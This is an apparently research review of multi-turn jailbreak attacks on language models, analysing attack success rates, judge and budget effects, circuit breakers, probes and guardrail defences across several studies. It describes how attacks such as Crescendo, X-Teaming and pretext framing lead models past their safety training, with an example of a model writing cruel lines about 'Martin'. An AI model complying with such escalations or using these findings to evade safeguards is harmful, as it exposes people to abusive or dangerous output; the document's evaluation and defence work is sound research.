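Some of the published figures cannot be right. The seven multi-turn success rates for Qwen 3.5 27B as released match those for Llama 3.1 8B to two decimal places. Six of the seven rates for W-DOOR on Qwen 3.6 27B also match its rates on Llama. On the replayed Scale conversations, three rival methods have exactly the same rates on Gemma 3 1B as on Qwen 3.5 9B.

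These look like copying mistakes. None of them involves TRACE's own results in the main comparison, so its average of 28.98% is unaffected. The 51.88% for the best rivals might change if the true figures for W-DOOR on Qwen 3.6 27B are much lower. Because of the mistakes, we can't tell how much TRACE improved Qwen 3.5 27B, and the rest of the tables seem somewhat less reliable.

The comparison also favoured TRACE in several ways. Li and colleagues chose its settings on Llama 3.1 8B using the same attacks as in the final test, whereas the rival methods ran with published or default settings. These choices mattered greatly, since allowing 30 positions and alternatives instead of ten raised the average attack success rate on Llama from 27.14% to 57.06%, almost as high as with direct preference optimisation. The results for other numbers are hard to trust because two different attacks have identical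 rates at three of the seven values tried. The rival methods also trained with a cap on gradient size, while TRACE did not. On the two largest models, W-DOOR ran without its token weights, the feature that distinguishes it from DOOR.

The results on the other four models are some evidence against tuning to the test, because the gains were also large with mostly the same settings. But these models faced the same seven attacks. A new attack, run by people who had no part in choosing the settings, would be a more convincing test.

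Li and colleagues report averages of five runs, all with the same random training seed. For Crescendo and STAR, which have 150 goals each, every rate for TRACE in the main results is a whole multiple of 1/150. A single run would produce such a multiple, but an average of five differing runs usually would not. The averages therefore give little idea of how much the results would vary between training runs with different seeds.

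The judge, GPT-4o mini, made at least one clear mistake. In a published example, the user asks for a letter threatening a man named Tom. The model warns against threats and writes no letter, but the judge labels the attack successful, even though its own explanation describes the reply as safe. The judge's error rate is unknown. Its errors probably don't account for the main result, since TRACE also beat the best rival by 22 to 39 points on the replayed Scale conversations, which a different judge scored.

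### The comparison that is missing

None of the models in this study were trained on conversations. Even for X-Boundary, a rival method whose developers had used multi-turn data, the study used only the 400 single prompts. The study therefore shows that a better objective helps when the training data consist of single prompts, but it does not test whether adding conversations would help further.

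Hu and colleagues found evidence that points the other way. On their small model, supervised training on conversations clearly beat supervised training on single prompts. But their single-prompt training used an ordinary loss, so a method like TRACE might have closed some of the gap.

Settling the matter would take four versions of one model, trained on the same harmful goals and the same amount of text:

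| | Ordinary loss | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | A | B |
| Conversations | C | D |

If the objective is the whole problem, B and D should resist multi-turn attacks about equally well, and both should beat C. If the missing conversations are the whole problem, C and D should do about equally well, and both should beat B. If D is clearly the best, each change adds something the other doesn't. The test would also need to include harmless conversations, so that no version could win by refusing more.

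The last outcome would not be surprising, since developers can combine the two changes, as *ShallowDefend* (2026) already does. It trains on multi-turn attacks and replaces the opening refusal with a short assessment and an explicit decision, which then governs the rest of the reply. In its model, the effect of safety training spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, instead of concentrating in the first few tokens.

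## The view that much of the gap comes from attempts and scoring

The explanations so far assume that models really are much weaker in conversations than on single prompts. A more sceptical view is that much of the reported gap comes from how researchers test them. A conversation gives an attacker several chances to succeed, and it produces more replies that a judge could mistake for successes. If this view is right, sending single prompts repeatedly and grading the replies in the same way would also reveal some of the weakness.

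### How attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 1 − 0.97¹⁰ of the time, or about 26%. A study that compared ten attempts in a conversation with a single prompt could therefore find a gap of 23 percentage points even if the conversation history had no effect.

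The formula works for a single goal, but it can greatly overstate the effect of repetition when applied to an average over many goals, because the same 3% average can arise in different ways.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average success after ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 3% for every goal | 26% |
| 30% for one goal in ten, zero for the rest | 10% |
| 100% for three goals in 100, zero for the rest | 3% |

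The chance of success does vary a lot between real goals. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench prompts. The formula fit each individual prompt, but for most models the average success rate across prompts approached 100% much more slowly, because some prompts had a tiny chance of success on each attempt. They describe this average with a power law: its negative logarithm after k attempts is proportional to k^(−b), for some constant b. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average follows a power law this closely, but its own model also lets the chance of success vary between prompts.

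Because of this variation, a single-attempt success rate is a poor guide to how often repeated attempts succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts from Llama 2 chat models, at several levels of randomness. The single-attempt rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest levels. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with randomness, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

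Attempts within a conversation also affect one another. An early refusal can make later refusals more likely, as Scale's red-teamers noticed with LAT, and a helpful reply may make them less likely. Some turns hardly count as attempts. The opening question about office roasts could not have produced the cruel message about Martin, so that four-turn conversation contained perhaps two real attempts.

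*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its attack succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five, and attributes the increase to the attacker's use of feedback and gradual build-up. Five independent attempts at 35% would reach 88% if every goal were equally hard, so repetition alone could explain the whole increase. But if a single-turn attempt always worked on 35% of the goals and never on the rest, repetition would add nothing, and the whole increase would come from the conversation. The two success rates don't show which case is closer to the truth.

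### How extra replies turn into successes

Researchers also have to decide which replies in a conversation count toward an attack's success. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, tested a range of attacks on 159 HarmBench goals and scored the replies with the HarmBench classifier. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the GOAT attack succeeded on 5.0% of the goals when only the last reply counted and on 66.7% when any of the first ten replies could count. Success rates for other attacks changed far less. Crescendo's, for example, went from 48.4% to 56.6%.

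The two sets of figures probably come from different runs or settings, because for one attack on another model the any-reply rate is lower than the last-reply rate, which is impossible if both describe the same conversations. Still, GOAT's increase is too large to dismiss. Counting any reply is reasonable, since a user who gets a harmful answer at turn 4 still has it after a refusal at turn 5. But a single prompt sent once has only one reply to grade, so comparing it with a multi-turn attack scored this way is unequal.

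Partial answers make the problem worse. One judge prompt that Zhang and colleagues reproduce gives, as an example of a success, a reply in which the model apologises, offers something related to the task and warns that the activity is illegal. Another prompt scores replies from 1 to 5 and reserves the 5 for full compliance. If a chatbot declined to humiliate Martin but offered one mild joke about his presentations, judges using these two prompts might well disagree.

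Many attack programs also run a judge after every reply and stop when it labels the reply a success. Feng and colleagues point out that a language model's verdict can vary even at its least random setting, so the attack may stop at a reply that the judge accepted by chance. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of safe replies as jailbreaks, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 18% over ten safe replies and 64% over 50.

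### Five attacks under the same limits

Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of budget and judge in MT-JailBench, a framework published in May 2026 for running different multi-turn attacks under the same conditions. They tested five published attacks on four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 (since superseded), using 159 HarmBench behaviours. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the attackers' messages.

The researchers first ran each attack with a budget based on its original paper, up to 50 interactions, where an interaction is one message and its reply. They then ran it with at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Conversations could last up to five turns in both cases. The researchers also rescored the results, counting a success only if three judges agreed.

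| Target and attack | Original budget, own judge | Ten interactions, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Ten interactions, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5: Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5: ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5: Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5: X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
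| GPT-4o: Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o: Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o: ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o: Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o: X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |

With the smaller budget, X-Teaming's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 56.6% to 31.8%, while Crescendo's stayed near 24%. X-Teaming normally restarts with a new plan when one fails, so the limit affected it more. Crescendo never restarted in either setting and retried a turn only after a clear refusal, so it may have left much of the larger budget unused.

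The X-Teaming result also shows that real attempts are far from independent. If every ten interactions were a separate attempt with a 31.8% chance of success, five times the budget would have produced a success rate of 85%. The actual rate was 56.6%, presumably because plan after plan failed on some of the same goals.

The choice of judge mattered even more for some attacks. Foot-in-the-Door's rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three judges had to agree. The lower figure probably understates what the attack could do, because the attack stopped as soon as its own judge accepted a reply. With a stricter judge, it would have continued past partial answers and might have obtained a full one. The three judges were the same model, GPT-4o, given three different prompts, so they may make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report no check against human labels.

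On GPT-4o, the highest attack success rate fell from 92.5% (Chain of Attack) without the controls to 67.3% (Crescendo) with both, a drop of about a quarter. On GPT-5, it fell from 81.1% (Chain of Attack) to 25.2% (X-Teaming), a drop of more than two-thirds.

However, MT-JailBench didn't run any single-turn attack under the same limits. Ten independent attempts would reach a 25.2% success rate if each had a 2.9% chance of success, and 67.3% if each had a 10.6% chance, assuming equally hard goals. A good single-turn attack might achieve either per-attempt rate. MT-JailBench therefore lowers the reported success rates of multi-turn attacks but doesn't measure how much better they are than single prompts.

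The sceptical argument is weaker against studies of training, which usually test both versions of a model with the same attack and judge. But allowing many attempts can hide progress. If training halves the chance of success per attempt from 3% to 1.5%, the success rate after 70 independent attempts falls only from 88% to 65%. X-Teaming typically used about 70 turns per goal in the *TRACE* experiments, so its high success rates may hide a larger improvement per attempt.

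### Single prompts and conversations with similar budgets

Comparing attacks at one fixed budget can still mislead. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 single-turn attacks the same number of messages to the target. Against Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama Guard 4 as judge, an attack that refines its prompts (TAP) succeeded on 60.5% of the goals within five messages, while one that sends random variations of a request (Best-of-N) succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 messages, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. The ranking of single-prompt and multi-turn attacks could also reverse as the budget grows, since gradual escalation uses several messages before it has a real chance of success. *Fair ASR* does not yet cover multi-turn attacks.

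Other comparisons do include conversations, but they don't hold the number of messages equal. *MultiBreak* allows one attempt of each type and counts a whole conversation as one attempt. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) presented attacks in both forms and found average success rates of 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for conversations. This small gap fits with Ha and colleagues' results from merging conversations into single prompts.

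*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the *Fair ASR* team, comes closer to a fair test. It compares three single-turn attacks with multi-turn attacks limited to five turns per attempt. Four of the multi-turn attacks follow a preset procedure, and the others use a model trained to attack over several turns. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates in each group on 159 HarmBench goals, as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

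| Target | Single-turn attacks | Multi-turn, preset procedure | Multi-turn, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.6–71.1% | 34.6–64.2% | 74.6–90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0–46.5% | 18.2–38.4% | 60.8–84.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.5–3.8% | 6.9–40.9% | 67.1–83.6% |

On the first two models, the best single-turn attack beat all four preset multi-turn attacks, which is consistent with the sceptical view. On GPT-OSS-20B, every multi-turn attack beat every single-turn one. The trained multi-turn attackers beat every single-turn attack on all three models, but some were trained against the same model they were tested on, so their lead may come more from that training than from using multiple turns. Multiple turns may matter most against models that have learned to refuse single prompts well. But the attacks also differed in which model wrote the messages and how many messages they used,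 so the difference in results may not be due to the multi-turn format.

The single-turn attacks in this comparison were not the strongest available either. In their later equal-budget tests, He and colleagues found that the single-turn attack ReNeLLM succeeded on at least 97% of HarmBench goals against both GPT-OSS models, using fewer than eight messages per goal on average. PAIR, which had succeeded on 3.1% of the goals against GPT-OSS-20B in the earlier study, reached at least 30.5% on both models with up to 100 messages. The judge had also changed, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable. Even so, the later results make it doubtful that GPT-OSS-20B resists single prompts as well as the earlier study suggested.

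### An experiment to separate conversation from repetition

A direct test would give the same attacking model the same goals, target and judge, with ten messages per goal, under three conditions.

| Condition | What the attacker does | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Sends the plain request ten times, each in a new chat | |
| Revise | Writes ten single prompts, each in a new chat, after reading the earlier replies | The benefit of changing the wording |
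| Converse | Sends ten messages and can continue the chat or start a new one | The benefit of conversation history |

The Scale AI study by Li, Han and colleagues lacks the "revise" condition as a control. The attacking model would need equally good instructions for single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of a badly designed single-turn attack for a benefit of conversation.

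Messages are a sensible unit for an attack budget because every attack sends them, researchers can count them, and commercial services limit them. But attacks that send the same number of messages can require very different amounts of computation. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured attacks by the number of calculations they require. Against one 8-billion-parameter model, a template-based attack needed about 41 trillion calculations per prompt on average to succeed on half of the HarmBench goals, while one that searched with the model's gradients needed about 521 trillion.

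Long conversations can also take more computation, because a model that doesn't store its earlier calculations has to process all the earlier turns again with each new message. If every exchange has the same length, such a model processes 5.5 times as much text in one chat of ten exchanges as in ten separate chats of one exchange each. The experiment should therefore report computation as well as the number of messages.

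A judge that played no part in steering the attacks should grade all the replies after the attacks end. Each condition would then have ten graded replies per goal, so the judge would have the same number of chances to make a mistake in each. People should also check a sample from each condition, in case the judge makes more mistakes on conversations than on single prompts. Since a user can assemble harmful material from several partial answers, the judge should also assess the ten replies for each goal together, whether they came from one chat or ten.

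The results should show the success rate after each message, because conversations may succeed less often than single prompts at first and more often later. They should also include several runs per goal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the chance of success as an unknown quantity to estimate, and repeated runs would allow this for each goal. With one run on each of 159 goals and success rates near 25%, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about five percentage points if we treat the samples as independent, so a gap of less than about ten points could easily be chance.

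Researchers could add a test from *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026), which keeps the attacker's later messages unchanged and measures how much of the earlier history can be removed. Running it on the successful conversations would show whether the history was still necessary once the attacker had written the final messages. Researchers should also rerun the same conversations with their full history, since an attack that succeeded by luck will sometimes fail the second time even with nothing removed.

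If "revise" succeeded as often as "converse", developers would have little reason to treat conversation as a separate weakness. They would do better to lower the chance of success per attempt or limit how often a user can try. Cutting that chance from 3% to 0.3% would reduce the success rate over ten independent attempts from 26% to 3%. If "converse" succeeded clearly more often, repetition and scoring could not explain the remaining gap. Comparing a version of the model trained on single prompts with one trained on conversations would then show whether conversational data closes that gap or just makes the model more resistant in all three conditions.

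## Whether a conversation changes how the model reads a request

If repetition explains why multi-turn attacks work, a harmful message should succeed about as often on its own as at the end of a conversation, whereas the rates should differ if the conversation itself matters. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' replies to identical messages with and without the preceding conversation, and by examining what happens inside a model as it processes them.

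### The same last message with and without its history

In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) had GPT-5 fill in templates to produce 1,500 scripts of five user messages each. The first four messages led up to a harmful request, and the fifth made it. Seven models received each script in full, and then the fifth message alone in a new chat. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the replies and agreed with human labels 98% of the time. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

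| Model | Illegal activities, last message alone | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, last message alone | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
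| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Repetition cannot plausibly explain the rise from 0.7% to 33.5% for GPT-4o mini. Even if all five messages had been independent attempts, each with a 0.7% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded only about 3.5% of the time.

But the conversation history made almost no difference to Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it made GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini somewhat safer on offensive content. The scripts also followed just two templates, one for each type of harm. The researchers chose these templates after testing which framings worked best, so the results don't describe conversations in general.

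Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a defence they call pretext stripping, in which the safety system also judges the last message without its history. This can help when the history makes a harmful request look acceptable. It could have protected GPT-4o mini from most of the requests about illegal activities, because the last message named the activity. It would do little in the conversation about Martin, where the last message asks for two lines about "him" and only the history shows who he is and that the request is harmful.

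Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared versions of multi-turn attacks that had the same context length or the same number of queries. They found evidence that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker arranged the steps than on context length or query count. This is also evidence that repetition isn't the whole explanation, and it suggests that a long history is not enough by itself.

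### How circuit breakers work

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called a representation, for every token. In Llama 3 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, and researchers can treat the list as a direction in space. Circuit breakers, the defence behind RR in Scale AI's study, change the directions that correspond to harmful content.

Training starts with two copies of the model, one of them frozen. Both process the same examples of harmful replies, and training changes the other copy so as to reduce

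loss = max(0, cos(r_old, r_new))

Here r_old and r_new are the two copies' representations of the same text at a chosen layer, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss changes the new representation to bring the cosine down to 0. The model then has trouble continuing the harmful text and may produce nonsense. A second loss keeps its representations of harmless examples close to the originals.

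The defence therefore depends on the model representing a harmful reply roughly as it did during training. If a conversation changes that representation enough, the circuit breaker may not trigger.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft tested the circuit-breaker defence with Crescendo, the program that escalates gradually. They gave Crescendo ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns per run and ten chances to go back and try again. It succeeded in 54.2% of runs against the circuit-breaker model. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks absent from the training data.

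These two figures come from different goals, judges and attack budgets, so the difference can't all be attributed to the conversation. A fairer comparison is with the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, against which Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time under the same conditions. Circuit breakers lowered its success rate by only ten percentage points, although so large a budget may hide a bigger improvement per attempt. The results also varied widely by goal, from 7.1% to 94.4% on the circuit-breaker model. The paper describes 20 runs per goal, but most of the rates are not multiples of 5%, so they evidently leave out some runs.

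### What the probes found

To see what had changed inside the model, Bullwinkel and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's representations of it. They trained the probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges to identify whether each token came from a harmful or harmless reply. The probes classified 99.7% of test tokens correctly for the original model and 99.9% for the circuit-breaker model.

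The researchers then studied five successful Crescendo conversations that they had carried out by hand, because the automated judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of success. In each one, they kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model saw before it. When the model saw only the last user message, the probes usually marked many of the reply's tokens as harmful. The share tended to fall as the researchers added earlier turns, usually with most of the drop coming from the first addition. When they replaced the history with a blunt request for the same material, the share rose again in every case.

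If Martin's conversation worked the same way, a probe would score the two cruel lines as harmful after an open request to humiliate him, but as much less harmful after three turns of joke-writing. A person who read all four turns would instead think worse of the last request.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message in a multi-turn attack lacks an explicitly harmful context, so the model's representations stay in a "benign" region and it complies. By the last turn, the model has everything it needs to produce the harmful reply, but it still represents that reply as harmless.

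The probes' near-perfect accuracy supports this less strongly than it seems to. The harmful and harmless examples came from two different datasets, so the probes might have distinguished them by something other than harm. Circuit-breaker training had also used these datasets and pushed their representations apart. The researchers also appear to have split the data by token, which would put tokens from the same reply in both the training and test sets.

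Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting some other difference between their training examples and Crescendo conversations. Length is an obvious candidate. They could have tested this by placing the same harmful reply after an equally long but unrelated conversation, but they did not.

Wording is another possible explanation for the shift. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. In the Microsoft study, the reply's wording stayed the same, so the shift must have come from the text before it. That text contained more alarming words in the blunt requests than in the conversations, and the probes may have responded partly to those words.

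### Accumulated text or separate turns

Bullwinkel and colleagues next pasted each conversation, including the model's earlier replies, into a single user message. The probes gave nearly the same readings as before, and the circuit-breaker model still complied in four of the five cases. The results depended on the accumulated text and hardly at all on the markers that show where one speaker stops and the other starts.

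They also prevented the model from using its own earlier replies while it processed the final one. In some conversations, the probes then rated the final reply as more harmful, so the earlier replies had helped to make it look harmless. In others, the rating changed little, and the user's messages were probably enough to make the reply look harmless.

The merged prompts that Ha and colleagues tested go further by leaving out the model's replies. On two collections of multi-turn attacks besides the Scale conversations, the merged prompt had a higher success rate than the multi-turn attack in 16 of 24 comparisons and tied in two, with an average lead of about four points. The earlier result was therefore not specific to the Scale conversations.

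Ha and colleagues also argue that some tactics depend on a real exchange, but their evidence is thin. Their leading example is a tactic that builds on an earlier refusal. Among the 18 Scale conversations that used it, merging lowered the harm score from high to zero in one conversation but raised it from zero to high in two.

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) provides some evidence that splitting a request into turns affects whether a model refuses it. It presented the same material as either a simulated dialogue or one continuous text. The dialogue succeeded more often than the continuous text, and both succeeded more often than a direct request. One proposed reason is that models learn to stay consistent across turns, so a model that appears to have agreed already is less likely to refuse. However, the method was designed around simulated dialogue, which may have favoured that format.

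The accumulated text seems to cause most of the change in how the model reads a request, and dividing that text into turns can add to the effect. The Microsoft study is the most direct evidence for the role of accumulated text, but it covers only five conversations, one attack and two closely related models.

### Registering harm without refusing

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, followed up with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three attacks: Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. They looked at the model's representation at the end of the user's message, before it had written any of its reply. From these they calculated a harmfulness direction,

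v = (average representation for harmful goals) − (average representation for harmless goals)

and scored new conversations by how far their representations pointed along v.

Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart in later turns, which seems to contradict the Microsoft result. Removing the history made them harder to tell apart, as one would expect if the evidence of harm builds up over the conversation. Merging the conversation into one message generally also made them harder to tell apart, whereas in the Microsoft study merging barely changed the probes' readings.

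Both studies could be right, because they measured different things. The user's request is often fairly explicit by the last turn, so the model's representation of that message may reflect the harm, while its representation of its own reply may still resemble an ordinary continuation of the conversation. Husieva and Alvarez also estimated a rough refusal direction by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, and found it only weakly related to the harmfulness direction. A model could therefore represent a conversation as harmful and still not refuse.

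The test may have made the two kinds of conversation too easy to separate. The harmful test goals were strongly harmful, while the harmless ones included asking why Napoleon invaded Russia, so the topic alone could have been enough to tell many of them apart. The study also measured correlations and did not test whether changing the representations changed the models' behavior.

Directions calculated from conversations separated harmful cases more reliably than those calculated from single prompts. The model may therefore contain the information a safety system needs, even if a detector built from single prompts misses it. A direction calculated from one attack worked less well on the others, especially when X-Teaming was involved, so a detector may need examples of several kinds of conversation history.

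A 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers* describes probes that predict, at every token of a reply, whether the whole exchange is harmful. The probes average their predictions over consecutive tokens, so one misleading token cannot block a harmless reply.

### Whether longer conversations are more dangerous

If the number of turns mattered in itself, attacks should work better as conversations get longer. The main comparison in *MultiBreak* fits this pattern, but it favours conversations that had already succeeded as attacks. At six turns, the advantage over single prompts reached 44.8 percentage points in one category of harm. That category was one of the five where single prompts had done worst, which exaggerates the contrast.

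A smaller test in the same paper avoids some of this selection. The researchers had their attack models write conversations for 50 new harmful goals, without training the models further. The table compares the success rates of these conversations with those of the original single prompts.

| Model | Single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
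| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversations succeeded more often than single prompts on all three models, by 3 to 13 points. Part of that gain probably came from wording, because the single prompts came from an existing collection, while models trained to write attacks produced the conversations. Longer conversations raised the success rate by only one or two points on two of the models and lowered it by six on Llama. With just 50 goals, these small differences could be due to chance. The longer conversations also strayed slightly further from the original goals, which may have lowered their success rate.

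Attack success rates also need caution because they depend on which model judges the replies. On the main MultiBreak dataset, Llama Guard counted 83.3% of attacks on the DeepSeek model as successful, while GPT-4o mini counted 26.6%. When people checked a sample of these verdicts, they agreed with Llama Guard far more often than with GPT-4o mini, but Llama Guard also wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless replies.

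### Guardrails trained on compressed conversations

If the text matters more than the turns, a guardrail model might not need to see a conversation in its original form. *Defensive M2S* tested this by training three guardrail models on 779 conversations, about half of them attacks. It reduced each conversation to the user's messages and arranged them as a bulleted list, a numbered list or something resembling computer code. It then ran the guardrails on 2,037 multi-turn attacks compressed in the same way. The table shows the share they caught, averaged over three training runs.

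| Guardrail | Full conversations | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Qwen3Guard scored highest, at 93.8%, while processing 94.6% fewer tokens per conversation. At least one guardrail could therefore detect most attacks without being given the turns or the chat model's replies. But compression made the other two guardrails worse in every format.

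The form of the input evidently still had a large effect on Qwen3Guard. Its detection rate was 60 points higher when the messages were in a bulleted list than when the same messages were in a numbered list, in the same order. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test either, so we can't tell whether the bullets made Qwen3Guard better at recognising attacks or just more likely to flag any input.

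LlamaGuard did much better on a smaller set of 195 conversations, where it caught 98% of attacks in every format and wrongly flagged at most 2.2% of the harmless conversations.

Compression also discards evidence. In Martin's case, the user's four messages are enough to reveal the aim. But if the user had written only "sharper" and "again" after the first draft, the cruelty would have appeared mainly in the model's replies, which these guardrails did not receive.

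### What the training data may have lacked

Safety training may therefore have lacked histories that make a harmful request look like the natural next step, rather than conversations with many turns. A dataset could contain thousands of ten-turn conversations and still have few such histories. A single prompt can also contain one, for example when a user pastes in an email thread or a chat log and asks the model to continue it. Developers who add only conversations could miss these prompts.

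They would do better to vary the history deliberately while keeping the last message the same. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's scripts, the right response is the same with or without the history, so examples like these would teach a model not to be swayed by a pretext. In other cases the right response depends on the history. The model should refuse a request for two lines on how little anyone would miss "him" after the conversation about Martin, but the same request would be fine after a conversation about a villain in a comedy sketch. A model trained on both kinds of example could not do well by counting turns or by judging the last message alone.

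Developers could also train one version of a chat model on live conversations and another on the same conversations pasted into single prompts, then test both versions in both formats. If the accumulated text matters most, each version should do nearly as well in the other format. If the version trained on pasted text failed in live conversations, the division into turns, or the model's part in creating the history, would matter more than the Microsoft study suggests.

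## Whether training on some conversational attacks protects against others

Conversational training data will close the gap only if a model trained on some multi-turn attacks also resists others. Miah and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by running the same seven attacks against six existing defences and their own method, trajectory-reasoning TRACE, which is unrelated to the single-turn TRACE of Li and colleagues.

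### Six existing defences

All the defences protected the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Three of the existing defences leave the model unchanged. Self-Reminder adds safety instructions to the conversation, the guardrail model Llama Guard 3 checks each reply, and the NBF filter blocks turns it predicts will lead to unsafe content. NBF's training conversations came from four attacks, including ActorAttack and Crescendo.

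The other three retrain the model. X-Guard was trained on 10,000 general examples and 20,000 of the XGuard-Train conversations, which came from X-Teaming. Red-Queen-Guard was trained on 11,200 preference pairs built with Red Queen, an attack in which the user claims to be trying to stop someone else from doing harm. STAIR was trained to reason about safety before answering, but its 50,000 training examples were all single-turn.

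Miah and colleagues used 120 harmful behaviours from HarmBench and a similar list, JailbreakBench. Qwen3 32B wrote most of the attackers' messages, and GPT-5.2 judged the replies. The seven attacks included ICON, which places the request in an invented document that seems to justify it, and AMA, which approaches the goal through an analogy. The table shows the success rates of four attacks, the average across all seven, and the share of PHTest prompts that the model still answered in full. PHTest contains 2,077 harmless prompts that sound harmful.

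| Defence | X-Teaming | ICON | Foot-in-the-Door | AMA | Average of seven attacks | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 48.3% | 74.9% | 93.2% |
| Self-Reminder | 71.7% | 61.7% | 40.8% | 25.2% | 44.0% | 59.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.2% | 70.0% | 25.8% | 36.5% | 55.1% | 88.6% |
| X-Guard | 58.3% | 65.0% | 37.5% | 23.3% | 44.4% | 83.3% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 30.8% | 80.0% | 47.5% | 28.3% | 37.5% | 71.1% |
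| NBF | 85.8% | 7.5% | 74.2% | 31.7% | 50.6% | 82.5% |
| STAIR | 44.2% | 69.2% | 24.2% | 20.0% | 31.4% | 44.1% |
| Trajectory-reasoning TRACE | 20.8% | 1.7% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 14.5% | 93.0% |

The attacks had different budgets, from three conversations per behaviour for X-Teaming to up to nine short dialogues for AMA. Figures can therefore be compared within a column, but a higher rate in one column than in another doesn't prove that its attack is better.

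X-Guard's protection varied widely between attacks. It was trained on conversations generated by X-Teaming, which still succeeded against it on 58.3% of the behaviours. X-Guard did relatively better against Crescendo, ActorAttack, Foot-in-the-Door and AMA, cutting the success rate of each by more than half, though none of them was used to generate its training data.

Red-Queen-Guard had no X-Teaming conversations in its data either, but it cut that attack's success rate from 90.8% to 30.8%, a much larger reduction than X-Guard achieved. It cut ICON's success rate only from 86.7% to 80.0%. *RED QUEEN* (2024) had reported that Red-Queen-Guard lowered the success rate of the paper's own attack to below 1%, but that result did not predict well how it would perform against other attacks.

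NBF was trained on Crescendo, but the attack still succeeded on 60.0% of the behaviours, compared with 74.2% without a defence. NBF stopped ICON almost completely without having been trained on it. Whether a defence was trained on an attack is therefore a weak predictor of how well it will stop that attack. The type of defence and the strength of the attack also matter, and these six defences differ in too many ways for the comparison to separate the causes.

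### How trajectory-reasoning TRACE works

Trajectory-reasoning TRACE makes the model assess the whole conversation before each reply. The assessment is hidden from the user and has four steps:

1. The model lists any signs of manipulation, choosing from 11 kinds. These include emotional pressure, claims of authority, splitting a task into innocent-looking parts, and gradual escalation.
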